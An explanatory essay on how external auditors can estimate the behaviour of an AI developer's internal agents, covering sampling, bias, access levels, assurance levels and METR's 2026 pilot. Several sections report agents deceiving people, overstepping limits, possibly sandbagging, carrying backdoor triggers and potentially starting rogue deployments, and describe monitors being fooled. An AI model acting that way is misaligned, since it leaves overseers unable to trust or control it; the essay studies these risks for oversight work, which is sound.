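# How much of an AI developer's internal activity an external auditor must observe to estimate its behaviour

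## The auditor's task and the basic terms of estimation

In an external audit of an AI developer, an outside party examines the company and reports whether its systems and conduct match its claims and meet the relevant standards. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say that independent experts should check the safety and security claims of the companies with the most capable models, and assess their systems and practices, with secure access to non-public information. Like a financial auditor, an AI auditor reads a fraction of the records and draws a conclusion about the whole.

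That last step is an estimation problem, because a large AI developer produces far more activity than any outsider can review. AI systems now do much of the work, and some of it leaves records that the auditor cannot reach, or no records at all. How much the auditor must see depends heavily on what the auditor wants to know.

### What goes on inside an AI developer

A training run is a long computation in which many chips adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on large collections of text and on practice tasks. One run yields many saved versions of the model. Engineers train some of these further for particular purposes and discard most of the rest.

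Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own AI models inside the company, often before release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early study of the subject, defines the term in much the same way. Some models used internally are never released to the public. Stricter definitions cover only systems that nobody outside the company can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) objects to these definitions and prefers to count any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, producing training data or testing other models. An auditor has good reason to use this broader definition, because under the stricter ones a model's internal work stops counting once customers get access, even though the model goes on doing the same work.

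People now do much of this work through AI agents. An AI agent is a system that carries out a multi-step task for a person by using tools, reading files, running commands and changing code or documents by itself. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied the use of OpenAI's agent, Codex, in *The Shift to Agentic AI* and found that nearly everyone inside OpenAI uses it. In June 2026 the median researcher there generated more than 50 times as much AI output as in November 2025. By mid-August OpenAI's research teams were running 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes researchers who run agents all day, often several at once, while people still set the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

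An agent run is one AI agent working on one task from start to finish. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a training run has slowed down. The agent opens the logs, tries some commands, edits a settings file and reports back. The transcript is the stored record of that agent run: the messages, the actions and their results, and sometimes the reasoning that the model wrote out. It is the auditor's basic unit of evidence. It will show that the agent edited the settings file, but usually not what a different agent did with that file the next morning.

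A transcript also does not record the decisions that set the agent to work. Separate teams make those decisions, and one might give its agents broad permissions and log everything they do, while another runs agents on its own machines and logs very little. If a manager lets agents change the training code without human review, the only record may be a line in the minutes of a meeting.

### Why tests of released models miss much of this

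Many developers' safety policies, and much early work by outside evaluators, focused on testing a model shortly before its release. In January 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pointed out that such a test comes too late to catch misbehaviour during training or during internal use before release. METR wanted to keep release tests, which can prevent harm by outside users, but it also wanted testing to start sooner and developers to disclose more.

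An evaluator who tests only the released product misses the developer's internal use, which can begin months earlier and involve different versions of the model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before releasing it to the public. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. The paper also describes internal versions without the public safety filters, models with access to training systems and security controls, and short-lived experimental variants.

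Even a careful test of the right model can mislead an auditor about the company. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for the mistake of finding a flagship product well controlled and assuming the same of the company's other models and internal tools, when at least one of them is much riskier. They also warn of "configuration drift", in which the company changes the model's instructions, tools or filters but not the model itself, so earlier findings no longer apply. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators could not have noticed either problem because they still had only the access that ordinary users have.

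One response is to assess the company instead of the product. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to recur at intervals, regardless of when models were released. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) judges this approach much more promising for risks from misaligned AI than assessing one model on its release. Assessing a company is also a harder statistical problem, because its activity consists of millions of events, most of which are over before the auditor arrives and cannot be queried at will like a single released model.

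### The example developer

The example developer is an invented company with 40 equally active teams. Its agents complete 1,000,000 runs a month, or 25,000 per team. This volume is modest by current standards, since OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand.

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often agents at the example developer break the rules. To make this question precise enough to answer, the auditor has to choose a period, a rule and a unit to count. For example, the auditor might measure the share of last month's agent runs in which the agent used an access key that nobody had given it for the task. This share is an estimand, the exact quantity an audit tries to estimate. In this example, its true value is 0.2%, or 2,000 runs, but nobody at the company knows that.

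A different unit would give a different estimand. If all 2,000 violations happened in one team, 8% of that team's runs broke the rule and the other 39 teams had no violations. If the violations were spread evenly, each team had 50. The share of runs with a violation is 0.2% either way, but the share of teams with a violation is 2.5% in the first case and 100% in the second.

The success rates of real agents are just as sensitive to the choice of tasks, so anyone who asks for one has to say which tasks count. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs and finish 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks in the software that runs finished models.

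The sampling frame is the list of records or systems from which an auditor can draw a sample. At the example developer, 30 teams send their transcripts to a central log, and the other 10 run their agents on machines that do not send transcripts there. The log is the sampling frame, and it holds 750,000 of the month's 1,000,000 runs. Coverage is the share of all relevant activity that the sampling frame contains, which here is 75%.

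An estimate is subject to two sorts of error, which behave very differently. Random error comes from chance in which records are sampled. Suppose 750 of the 750,000 runs from the 30 logged teams contain a violation, a rate of 0.1%. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts from the log will contain one violation on average, but more than a third of such samples will contain none, and a few will contain three or more. With 100,000 transcripts, the count will usually fall between about 80 and 120, which puts the estimate between 0.08% and 0.12%. Random error shrinks as the auditor reads more records, and reading the whole log would eliminate it.

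That auditor would report exactly 0.1%, half the true figure. The ten unlogged teams account for the other 1,250 violations, a rate of 0.5% among their runs, and reading more of the log would not reveal them. This is bias, an error that pushes the estimate in a consistent direction and does not shrink as the sample grows. A large sample makes bias more dangerous in one respect, because the narrow margin of error makes the estimate look accurate.

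The log can be biased even if every team acts in good faith. The ten teams may keep their own machines because they do unusual work, and that work may give agents more occasions to get around a restriction. Low coverage does not always cause bias, however. If the unlogged teams behaved just like the others, the log would give the right rate at 75% coverage, or even at 10%. The auditor cannot determine from the log alone whether the unlogged teams differ.

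Bias can also enter when someone reads the records. If the auditor screens transcripts with software that misses half of all violations, the estimate from the log falls to 0.05%, a quarter of the true rate. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in those five months, many of them from deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. Those figures give a rate of alerts, and estimating the rate of misbehaviour from them also requires knowing how much the monitor misses.

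### Five kinds of estimand

The share of runs with an unauthorised key is a rate, and a small gap in the log usually has little effect on a rate. If the log lacked only 1,000 of the million runs, the overall rate could shift by at most a tenth of a percentage point. That hardly matters for a practice that occurs in 20% of runs, but it could double the estimate for a violation that occurs in 0.1% of them.

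Other questions are about whether an event happened at all, such as whether any agent at the example developer copied a model's weights to an outside computer last month. One case in a million runs makes the answer yes, so here the 1,000 missing runs could determine the answer. One confirmed case is enough to settle the question, but a clean sample settles it only to the extent that the sample would probably have caught a case if there had been one. Single events can also matter a great deal to the public. One main subject of *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) was the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

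A maximum is the worst that a system can do, whether or not it has ever done it. An auditor might ask whether the example developer's most capable agent could switch off the monitoring software if it tried. A month of ordinary transcripts is poor evidence, because the agent may never have been asked to do this or tried it unprompted. The auditor has to run tests, but a failed test does not prove that the agent lacks the ability. The agent might have succeeded with a better set-up, and, as Delaney and colleagues note, a model may underperform on purpose. Part of METR's 2026 assessment concerned a maximum. METR judged that internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust against the company's countermeasures.

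To estimate a trend, the auditor measures how fast something is changing. At the example developer this might be the share of agents' code changes that no human reviews, which, let us say, rose from 10% in January to 20% in June. A constant bias does little harm to this estimate. If the records catch only half of the unreviewed changes in both months, the auditor sees 5% and then 10%, which is still a doubling. A change in coverage, however, distorts the trend. If the central log grew from 20 teams to 30 over the same months, the number of logged runs would rise by half even if the number of actual runs stayed the same. Fast growth also makes a sample go out of date quickly. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, valued the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers at list prices and found that it had recently doubled about every month. At that pace,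 each month contains about as much activity as all the earlier months combined.

The last kind of estimand is a causal effect. Suppose violations at the example developer rose in May, when the teams switched to a new model. The new model may have caused the rise, or the tasks may have become harder. The auditor could read every transcript and still not know which, because no transcript records what the old model would have done with May's tasks. It can help if the company gives the new model to 20 teams picked at random and leaves the other 20 with the old one, so that the auditor can compare them. The same difficulty arises in estimating how much agents speed up research. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress would probably not keep up with those measures because research has many bottlenecks.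 Experiments are easy to count, but working out how much progress the agents caused requires an estimate of what the researchers would have achieved without them.

### What decides how much an auditor must see

The share of a developer's internal activity that an auditor must observe depends on the quantity being estimated (the estimand), how the observed activity was chosen, and whether individual records can show the behaviour, so no single percentage is enough for every audit.

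Suppose agents at the example developer change code without human review in about 20% of runs. If the log is complete, a random sample of 1,000 transcripts, a thousandth of the month's activity, would usually give an estimate within two or three percentage points of the true figure. A sample of the same size would be about as accurate at a developer ten times as large. If the auditor is instead looking for a single run in which an agent copied the weights, the original sample has a one-in-a-thousand chance of including it.

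In the easy case, the estimate is reliable mainly because the transcripts are drawn at random. If the developer picked them instead, even 900,000 transcripts might be a worse guide than 1,000 random ones, because the remaining 100,000 could contain all of the month's violations or none.

Some behaviour does not show in any single transcript. Brundage and colleagues observe that individually safe parts can form an unsafe whole. For example, an agent in one team might write a script for copying files, an agent in a second team might widen the script's permissions for what looks like a routine reason, and an agent in a third team might run it on a folder of model weights. A random half of the month's transcripts would include all three records only about one time in eight. An auditor with the complete log would have all three, but could still judge each one harmless if they read them one at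 a time.

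## Kinds of access and what each can show

An auditor at the example developer might get a month of transcripts, an account for sending tasks to the newest model, or a desk in the office and permission to question anyone. Each arrangement provides a different kind of evidence, and more of one kind often cannot make up for the lack of another.

### Four kinds of access

The usual terms for kinds of access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs to a model and read the outputs, which is how most people use a chatbot. With grey-box access the auditor also sees some of what happens inside, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word. With white-box access the auditor can examine the whole model, including its weights, its activations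 (the numbers it computes between input and output) and its gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples.

The added term, outside-the-box access, means access to information around a model, such as training data, source code, internal test results, documents and staff. The example developer's central log also counts, because it records what agents did at work. Black-, grey- and white-box access form a scale, and outside-the-box access is separate from it. An auditor can have all of a model's weights without any information about the company, or read the company's internal documents without ever running the model.

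Suppose the auditor can only query the example developer's newest model, and gives it 10,000 tasks that each offer a chance to use an access key without permission. The share of tasks in which the model does so is its rate of unauthorised use on those tasks, which matches the rate in the company's own work if the tasks resemble the ones employees set. Queries also give a lower bound on the most the model can do, because a model that switches off a copy of the monitoring software once has shown that it can. The auditor can measure a trend by repeating the same tests on each new version. Black-box access can also help answer a causal question, such as whether the new model caused May's rise in violations, provided that the company still runs the old model and the auditor can give both models the same tasks. It cannot show whether an agent copied model weights to an outside computer last month,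 because a query starts a new run and does not retrieve an old one.

Grey-box access mainly helps an auditor estimate rates of rare behaviour, and the trends and comparisons built on them. If the model gives a forbidden command a probability of 1 in 100,000 at some step, an auditor who sees only the model's outputs will need about 100,000 queries, on average, to see the command once. An auditor who can also see the probabilities needs only one query to find the figure. For a command of several words, the auditor multiplies the probabilities of the successive words. However, the auditor cannot tell from the probabilities whether a little further training would bring back an ability that the developer had trained the model to suppress.

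White-box access lets the auditor do that training and observe the result, so it is the strongest kind of access for estimating a maximum. It also helps identify causes inside the model, because the auditor can disable one component and see whether the behaviour stops. But weights contain no record of how anyone used them, so an auditor with every weight at the example developer could not determine from them how many of last month's agents ran without monitoring.

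Outside-the-box access is the only kind that lets an auditor study past events. The auditor can use it to measure rates over real runs, examine single incidents, and follow trends across months, even if the company has since deleted the models it used then. It can also support a causal estimate if the records show which teams switched models and when. It provides only second-hand evidence about a maximum, through the company's own test results, and it cannot show what an agent would do in a situation that has never arisen at the company.

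### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

As of early 2024, all publicly known outside audits of the leading models had been black-box. Casper and colleagues argued from six premises, some stronger than others, that black-box access was not enough.

An auditor cannot try every possible input to a model, so queries can prove that a failure exists but cannot prove that none does, unless the auditor assumes something about the untried inputs. Suppose someone has secretly trained a model to misbehave when it reads one particular five-word phrase. A vocabulary of 10,000 common words allows 10²⁰ such phrases, so a million random guesses would have about a one in a hundred trillion chance of including the right one.

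When an auditor can only query a system, the results can be biased because they depend on which inputs the auditor considers relevant. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer those well without fixing the underlying fault. The auditor also cannot test the system's parts separately, and so cannot tell whether a safe answer came from the model or from a filter placed in front of it.

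The longest part of the paper argues that access to a model's internals gives auditors better tools. With gradients, an auditor can calculate which change to an input pushes the model towards a failure. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using white-box access to open models, then tried them on the closed ones. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo a language model's safety training almost entirely, which shows that the training had not removed the dangerous ability. An auditor limited to queries can show that a model does not pander to its users' politics only by collecting cases in which it did not. It is stronger evidence if a classifier trained on the model's activations cannot distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, although a better classifier might still find a difference.

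On this view, some faults come from how the developer built the model, and auditors can trace them to their source only with outside-the-box access. Researchers who audited widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. An auditor who knows which tests the developer has run can also focus on what it has not tried.

The fifth premise is that developers can give auditors deeper access without losing their secrets. An interface can run the auditor's code on the weights without letting anyone copy them, which the paper calls "de facto white-box" access. Auditors can also work in secure rooms at the company, under contracts like those used in finance. On-site inspection has a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. Finally, a weak audit can be worse than none if it leads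 people to trust a system more than they should, or if black-box testing becomes the norm.

Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should disclose their access and methods, and that closer scrutiny requires deeper access. They add that white-box and outside-the-box access are necessary for a rigorous audit but do not guarantee one.

The argument depends mainly on the premise about untried inputs. That premise is close to decisive for estimating a maximum, because a single untried input can overturn the answer. It matters much less for a rate, because an auditor can estimate it well from a random sample. The claims about reading a model's internals were the least well supported in 2024, and the paper itself calls thorough analysis of large models an open challenge.

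### The case for black-box access as the minimum

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, ask which evidence an auditor can tie to the particular system under audit. A developer could open up its training data, its training procedure, the structure of the untrained model, or the trained model. The same data, procedure or structure can produce many different models, which may differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, so even flawless training data proves little about the model trained on it. Only access to the trained model avoids this problem. The weakest form of that access is querying the model, known as black-box access, so they treat it as the least that any auditor should get.

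Access to the training procedure may also be useful to an auditor. Around 2017, one formula for ranking posts on Facebook gave an emotional reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company did not detect until 2019 that this weighting favoured emotional, often low-quality content. An earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify the weighting.

Black-box testing has considerable practical advantages. It exposes few trade secrets and little private data, and it lets the auditor try situations that have not yet come up. The same test works on different models, and keeps working when a developer redesigns one, so auditors can standardise it and repeat it cheaply. It also suits AI systems better than people, since a hiring manager who knows about a test can fake the answers. The results can still differ from how the system behaves in practice, although Cen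 and Alur write that a match is guaranteed. A model may underperform on purpose, a company may deploy a different configuration from the one it lends to the auditor, and their paper's closing pages list protection against manipulation as work still to do.

Its most useful contribution is a way of working out when black-box access is enough. The auditor writes the requirement as a function *g*, so that a model *f* complies when *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. If the rule is that violations may occur in at most 0.1% of tasks, then

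*g*(*f*) = P(violation) − 0.001,

where the probability is over tasks drawn from a known distribution. If the rule is that no input in a set *S* may cause harm above a limit *η*, then

*g*(*f*) = max over *x* in *S* of *ℓ*(*f*(*x*), *x*) − *η*,

where *ℓ* measures the harm of the output. Random queries estimate the probability in the first formula well and the maximum in the second badly. The paper's main example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Because that law is about rates of selection, Cen and Alur doubt that an auditor needs more than queries and a realistic set of test applicants.

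If the auditor presumes compliance until the evidence overturns it, the audit is a hypothesis test. Suppose a rule permits violations on at most 0.1% of tasks, and the auditor sets 10,000 tasks and will find against the developer only on seeing 18 or more violations. A model exactly at the limit would produce about ten, and the auditor would wrongly find against its developer about 1.4% of the time. A model with twice the permitted rate would produce about 20, and the auditor would detect the breach about 70% of the time. Presuming compliance also gives the developer little reason to hand over evidence, whereas having to prove compliance would give it a strong one.

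### Where the two positions conflict

The two papers' main claims are compatible, since something can be necessary without being sufficient. Cen and Alur agree that an auditor cannot learn anything from queries about a developer's intentions or whether it follows good practice. They also cite Casper and colleagues for the point that an auditor with deeper access can learn more about how to fix a fault.

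Casper and colleagues disagree with Cen and Alur about how much access should be normal. Casper and colleagues fear that black-box audits will become entrenched and give false comfort. Cen and Alur want them as a common minimum, and think that access to the whole development process is often unnecessary because a scalable audit can't be tailored to every system. Cen and Alur have the better case for measuring a hiring tool's selection rate, but Casper and colleagues are more persuasive when the auditor needs to estimate the worst that a powerful agent can do.

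To estimate a rate by queries, the auditor needs a realistic set of inputs. At the example developer, the only good description of what employees ask agents to do is in the company's own logs. An auditor estimating a rate inside a company therefore needs at least black-box access and some outside-the-box information.

Both papers also treat a model or a system as the subject of the audit. If the subject is the company instead, the argument about attribution is reversed. A transcript of an agent copying weights is direct evidence about the company's conduct, while a query to the same model is only suggestive. Evaluators have since moved towards auditing companies. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its risk assessment, along with other material. METR followed up in writing and in interviews,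 and one exchange helped Anthropic notice an internal miscommunication about training methods that might make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. Querying the model would probably not have revealed this miscommunication. A month later, METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company as an entity, using both model tests and information requested from the company.

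### Abstraction error and the AI Assurance Levels

An audit can be correct about everything it examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error: the auditor judges the whole organisation from a partial or simplified object, such as one model. Its forms include portfolio blindness, configuration drift, the assumption that safe parts add up to a safe whole, and mismatched security boundaries. In the last of these, a company may protect its public service well but its stored weights badly, so a thief who takes the weights can run the model without the public safeguards. At least two leading AI companies have lost research secrets to theft.

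In statistical terms, the auditor has a good estimate of the wrong estimand, and reading more records about the flagship product will not help.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far an audit has ruled out such errors. Each level adds to the access given at the level below. In the table, "red-teaming" means deliberate attempts to make a system fail, and "compute" means computing power.

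| Level and duration | Typical access | Methods | Can detect | Cannot detect | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: a few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with written reasoning and output scores; safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited red-teaming; document review; some interviews | Abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled prompting; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Achievable; early pilots done |
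| AAL-2, moderate: months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and test logs; compute and decision records; past incidents; staff from several functions | Repeating a sample of internal tests; extensive red-teaming; checks for deliberate underperformance; checks that the audited model is the deployed one | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; selective reporting of good test results | Problems in areas outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
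| AAL-3, high: several years | White-box access to all models; training data; compute accounts with cryptographic proof of origin; internal safety communications; authority to examine anything | Continuous automated monitoring; research on model internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Compromised monitoring tools; collusion between several parties; tampered hardware supplies | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 with prompt investment |
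| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; several independent teams; inspections at short notice | Hardware checks, including destructive tests of samples; unannounced visits; rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 with prompt investment |

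The AAL levels do not correspond exactly to terms such as "black-box" and "grey-box". Casper et al. classify output scores, from which anyone can compute the model's probabilities, as grey-box information, but the AAL framework lists them alongside black-box access at its lowest level. An audit report that says only "black-box" therefore leaves unclear whether the auditor had access to output scores.

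Audits cost more at higher levels. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

Paying for a higher level mostly lets the auditor make fewer assumptions. At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone and that the sampled areas are representative. Even at AAL-3, the auditor has to trust the monitoring tools and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent.

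The AAL-2 assumption that the audited areas are representative can fail even at an honest company. Suppose the auditor picks 10 of the example developer's 40 teams at random and reads all 250,000 of their runs. If the month's 2,000 violations are spread evenly over the teams, the auditor finds about 500 and correctly reports 0.2%. If one team committed all 2,000, the auditor has a three-in-four chance of missing that team and reporting zero. Otherwise the auditor finds all 2,000 and reports 0.8%. In this second case, the average over many such audits would be correct, but each audit would be wrong despite covering a quarter of the runs. If the company picks the ten teams, the average is no longer a reliable estimate either.

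An AAL-2 auditor can avoid relying on the assumption by claiming less. For this level, Brundage and colleagues offer the sample conclusion that the company followed its release procedure "for this deployment", which does not cover other deployments. A reader who wants to draw a conclusion about the whole company still has to make the assumption.

### METR's pilot as a test of middle-level access

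METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, shows what an auditor can learn with access between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR could query the best internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and read the models' raw reasoning. The companies also answered METR's requests for information, including on the models' capabilities and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after each company had approved which of its non-public facts could be included.

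METR organised the evidence around whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, and the types of access contributed differently to each. To assess means, the most that agents could do, METR ran tests, including six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges such as hacking METR's own infrastructure. To assess motive, it looked at incidents from public reports, private disclosures by the companies and cheating in its own tests. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to, but it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious steps to gain lasting power. The incidents show that agents deceive people and overstep their limits, but they are not a random sample, so they don't establish how often this happens.

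METR's assessment of opportunity depended most on what the companies told it. Real monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic disabled or fooled some of them, though METR judged that current models would find this very hard. An important piece of architectural evidence was that none of the companies' best models could carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. METR could not have established this by queries alone, and it makes the written reasoning much more informative. METR also relied on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible, which is the kind of trust that AAL-1 involves.

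METR's main conclusion was that internal agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not a highly robust one. It judged that agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a determined effort to shut it down. METR credits the depth of its access for letting it bound the risk without the caveats of its earlier work. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

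The companies could not veto the public report and saw a draft only a week before publication. But each could leave the pilot silently at any point before approving its non-public information for release. Readers therefore cannot tell from METR's account, which lists four participants and no departures, whether a fifth company joined and left.

The option matters because a company has more reason to leave after a bad private report than after a good one. Let *p* be the share of participating companies with a serious problem, and *q* the chance that such a company leaves, and suppose that the others always stay. The share with a serious problem among the companies in the public report is then

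*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*).

If half the companies have a problem and half of those leave, only a third of the companies in the report will have one. With only four companies and no published list of those that started, outsiders can't estimate *q*.

This selection would weaken some conclusions more than others. The conclusion that agents somewhere in the industry could plausibly start a small rogue deployment would hold regardless of which company left, because another company could only add to the evidence. The conclusion that agents could not make such a deployment highly robust sets an upper limit, which agents at the company that left might exceed. For the four companies in the report, both conclusions depend on METR's evidence about them.

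The option could also have shaped the content without anyone using it. METR acknowledges that the need for good working relationships affected both the pilot's design and smaller judgements, that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. But participation was voluntary, and a stricter rule might have kept some companies from joining. Publishing a list of participants at the start would have removed the secrecy while leaving companies free to quit.

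### How far access had come by late 2026

The January forecast was that AAL-2 would be achievable by early to mid-2026, with investment in protecting intellectual property and standardising methods. The METR pilot took place in that period but did not reach AAL-2. It covered one month and relied mainly on model tests and information supplied by the company, without the extensive checking of internal records and tests that AAL-2 requires.

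Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that the company had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Six METR employees received company equipment and office space and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, adds that Anthropic encouraged staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues, and gave up any veto over publication. On the organisational side, this meets much of AAL-2, though a few months late and at only one company. AAL-3 would require years of engagement, white-box access to every model and payment from a source other than the company.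 An audit at that level could at most have started by early 2027.

Older arrangements continued alongside the new one. Five days after the announcement, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an assessment based solely on the company's internal report. The terms let Anthropic veto publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, they could check little more than whether the company's argument was internally consistent.

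METR, which reviewed another section of the same risk report, had much more evidence. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR, unlike the other reviewer, could therefore compare the company's account with other internal evidence. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two reviews covered different subjects, so the difference in access may not explain the difference in findings.

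The public may not see the evidence that deeper access gives an auditor. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. An assurance level describes how confident the auditor can be, so readers who cannot see the evidence have to decide how far to trust the auditor's judgement.

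Audit methods were also less developed than access. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warned in September that companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly verify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said of the METR arrangement that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access (reported by EconoTimes). If two teams with the same access would reach different answers, the remaining error comes from the method, and more access will not remove it.

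## How many records a random sample needs

Suppose the example developer's log now covers all 40 teams, a random-number generator picks the transcripts, every violation is visible in the transcript of its own run, and the auditor judges each transcript correctly. Real audits can violate any of these four assumptions. *ASSERT* (2026), a paper on audits of generative AI, points out that drawing more transcripts reduces uncertainty only about the population they came from. When the assumptions hold, the only error left comes from chance in which transcripts are picked, and the auditor can work out its likely size before reading any of them.

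### Estimating a rate

Say that agents edit files outside their assigned folder in about 5% of runs, and the auditor wants to measure this rate to within one percentage point. Let *p* be the true rate and *n* the number of runs in the sample. Different random samples give different estimates, and the typical gap between the estimate and the truth is the standard error:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

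About 95% of samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. The auditor therefore sets 1.96 standard errors equal to the chosen margin *e* and solves for *n*:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*e*² = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95/0.01² ≈ 1,825.

The company's total number of runs does not appear in this formula, because a random draw has a 5% chance of turning up a case whether it comes from a million runs or a hundred million. The total matters only through a correction for the fact that the auditor never reads the same run twice, so each run read leaves slightly less unknown. If the company has *N* runs, the number needed falls to

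*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)/*N*).

The required sample is 1,822 runs at the example developer, or about one run in 550, and 1,825 at a developer with a hundred million runs a month, or about one in 55,000. The correction matters only when the sample is a sizeable part of the whole. It lowers the number to about 1,700 for a single team's 25,000 runs, and to about 955 for a small project with 2,000 runs.

*Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) gives an equivalent formula for estimating how common a disease is among animals. The formula takes the margin as a fraction of the rate, so a margin of one percentage point on a rate of 5% is 0.20. An auditor who entered 0.01 by mistake would get a sample size of about 422,000 runs, because the margin would then be 0.05 percentage points.

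To use the formula, the auditor also has to guess the rate before the audit begins. An auditor with no idea can assume the worst case, 50%, and read 9,604 runs for a margin of one point. Halving the margin quadruples the sample. Rare behaviour also requires a larger sample, because a margin of one point is useless for a violation that occurs in 0.2% of runs. To estimate that rate to within a fifth of its value, the same relative accuracy as one point on 5%, the auditor would have to read about 45,700 of the million runs.

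### Finding at least one case

If the question is whether something happened at all, the auditor needs to know the detection probability, the chance that an audit finds at least one instance of something that did happen. In a random sample of *n* runs out of *N*, any particular bad run escapes with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. If there are *D* bad runs, all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)ᴰ, so

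detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)ᴰ.

The exact figure is very slightly higher, because each bad run that escapes takes up one of the unread places and makes the others a little more likely to be in the sample. Setting the detection probability to 95% and solving for *n* gives

*n* ≈ *N* × (1 − 0.05^(1/*D*)).

| Bad runs among 1,000,000 | Runs to read for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
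|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,500 |
| 100 | 29,500 |
| 10 | 259,000 |
| 2 | 776,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 |

If the log contains 100 bad runs, an auditor who reads a random 3% of it will probably find at least one. The chance of finding a single bad run equals the share of the log that the auditor reads.

The number of transcripts an auditor needs depends on the developer's size if the auditor wants to detect a fixed number of bad runs, but hardly at all if the auditor wants to detect a fixed rate. At a developer with a hundred million runs, finding one of 100 bad runs would take about 2.95 million transcripts. If bad runs were as common there as at the example developer, there would be 10,000 of them, and finding one would take about 30,000 transcripts.

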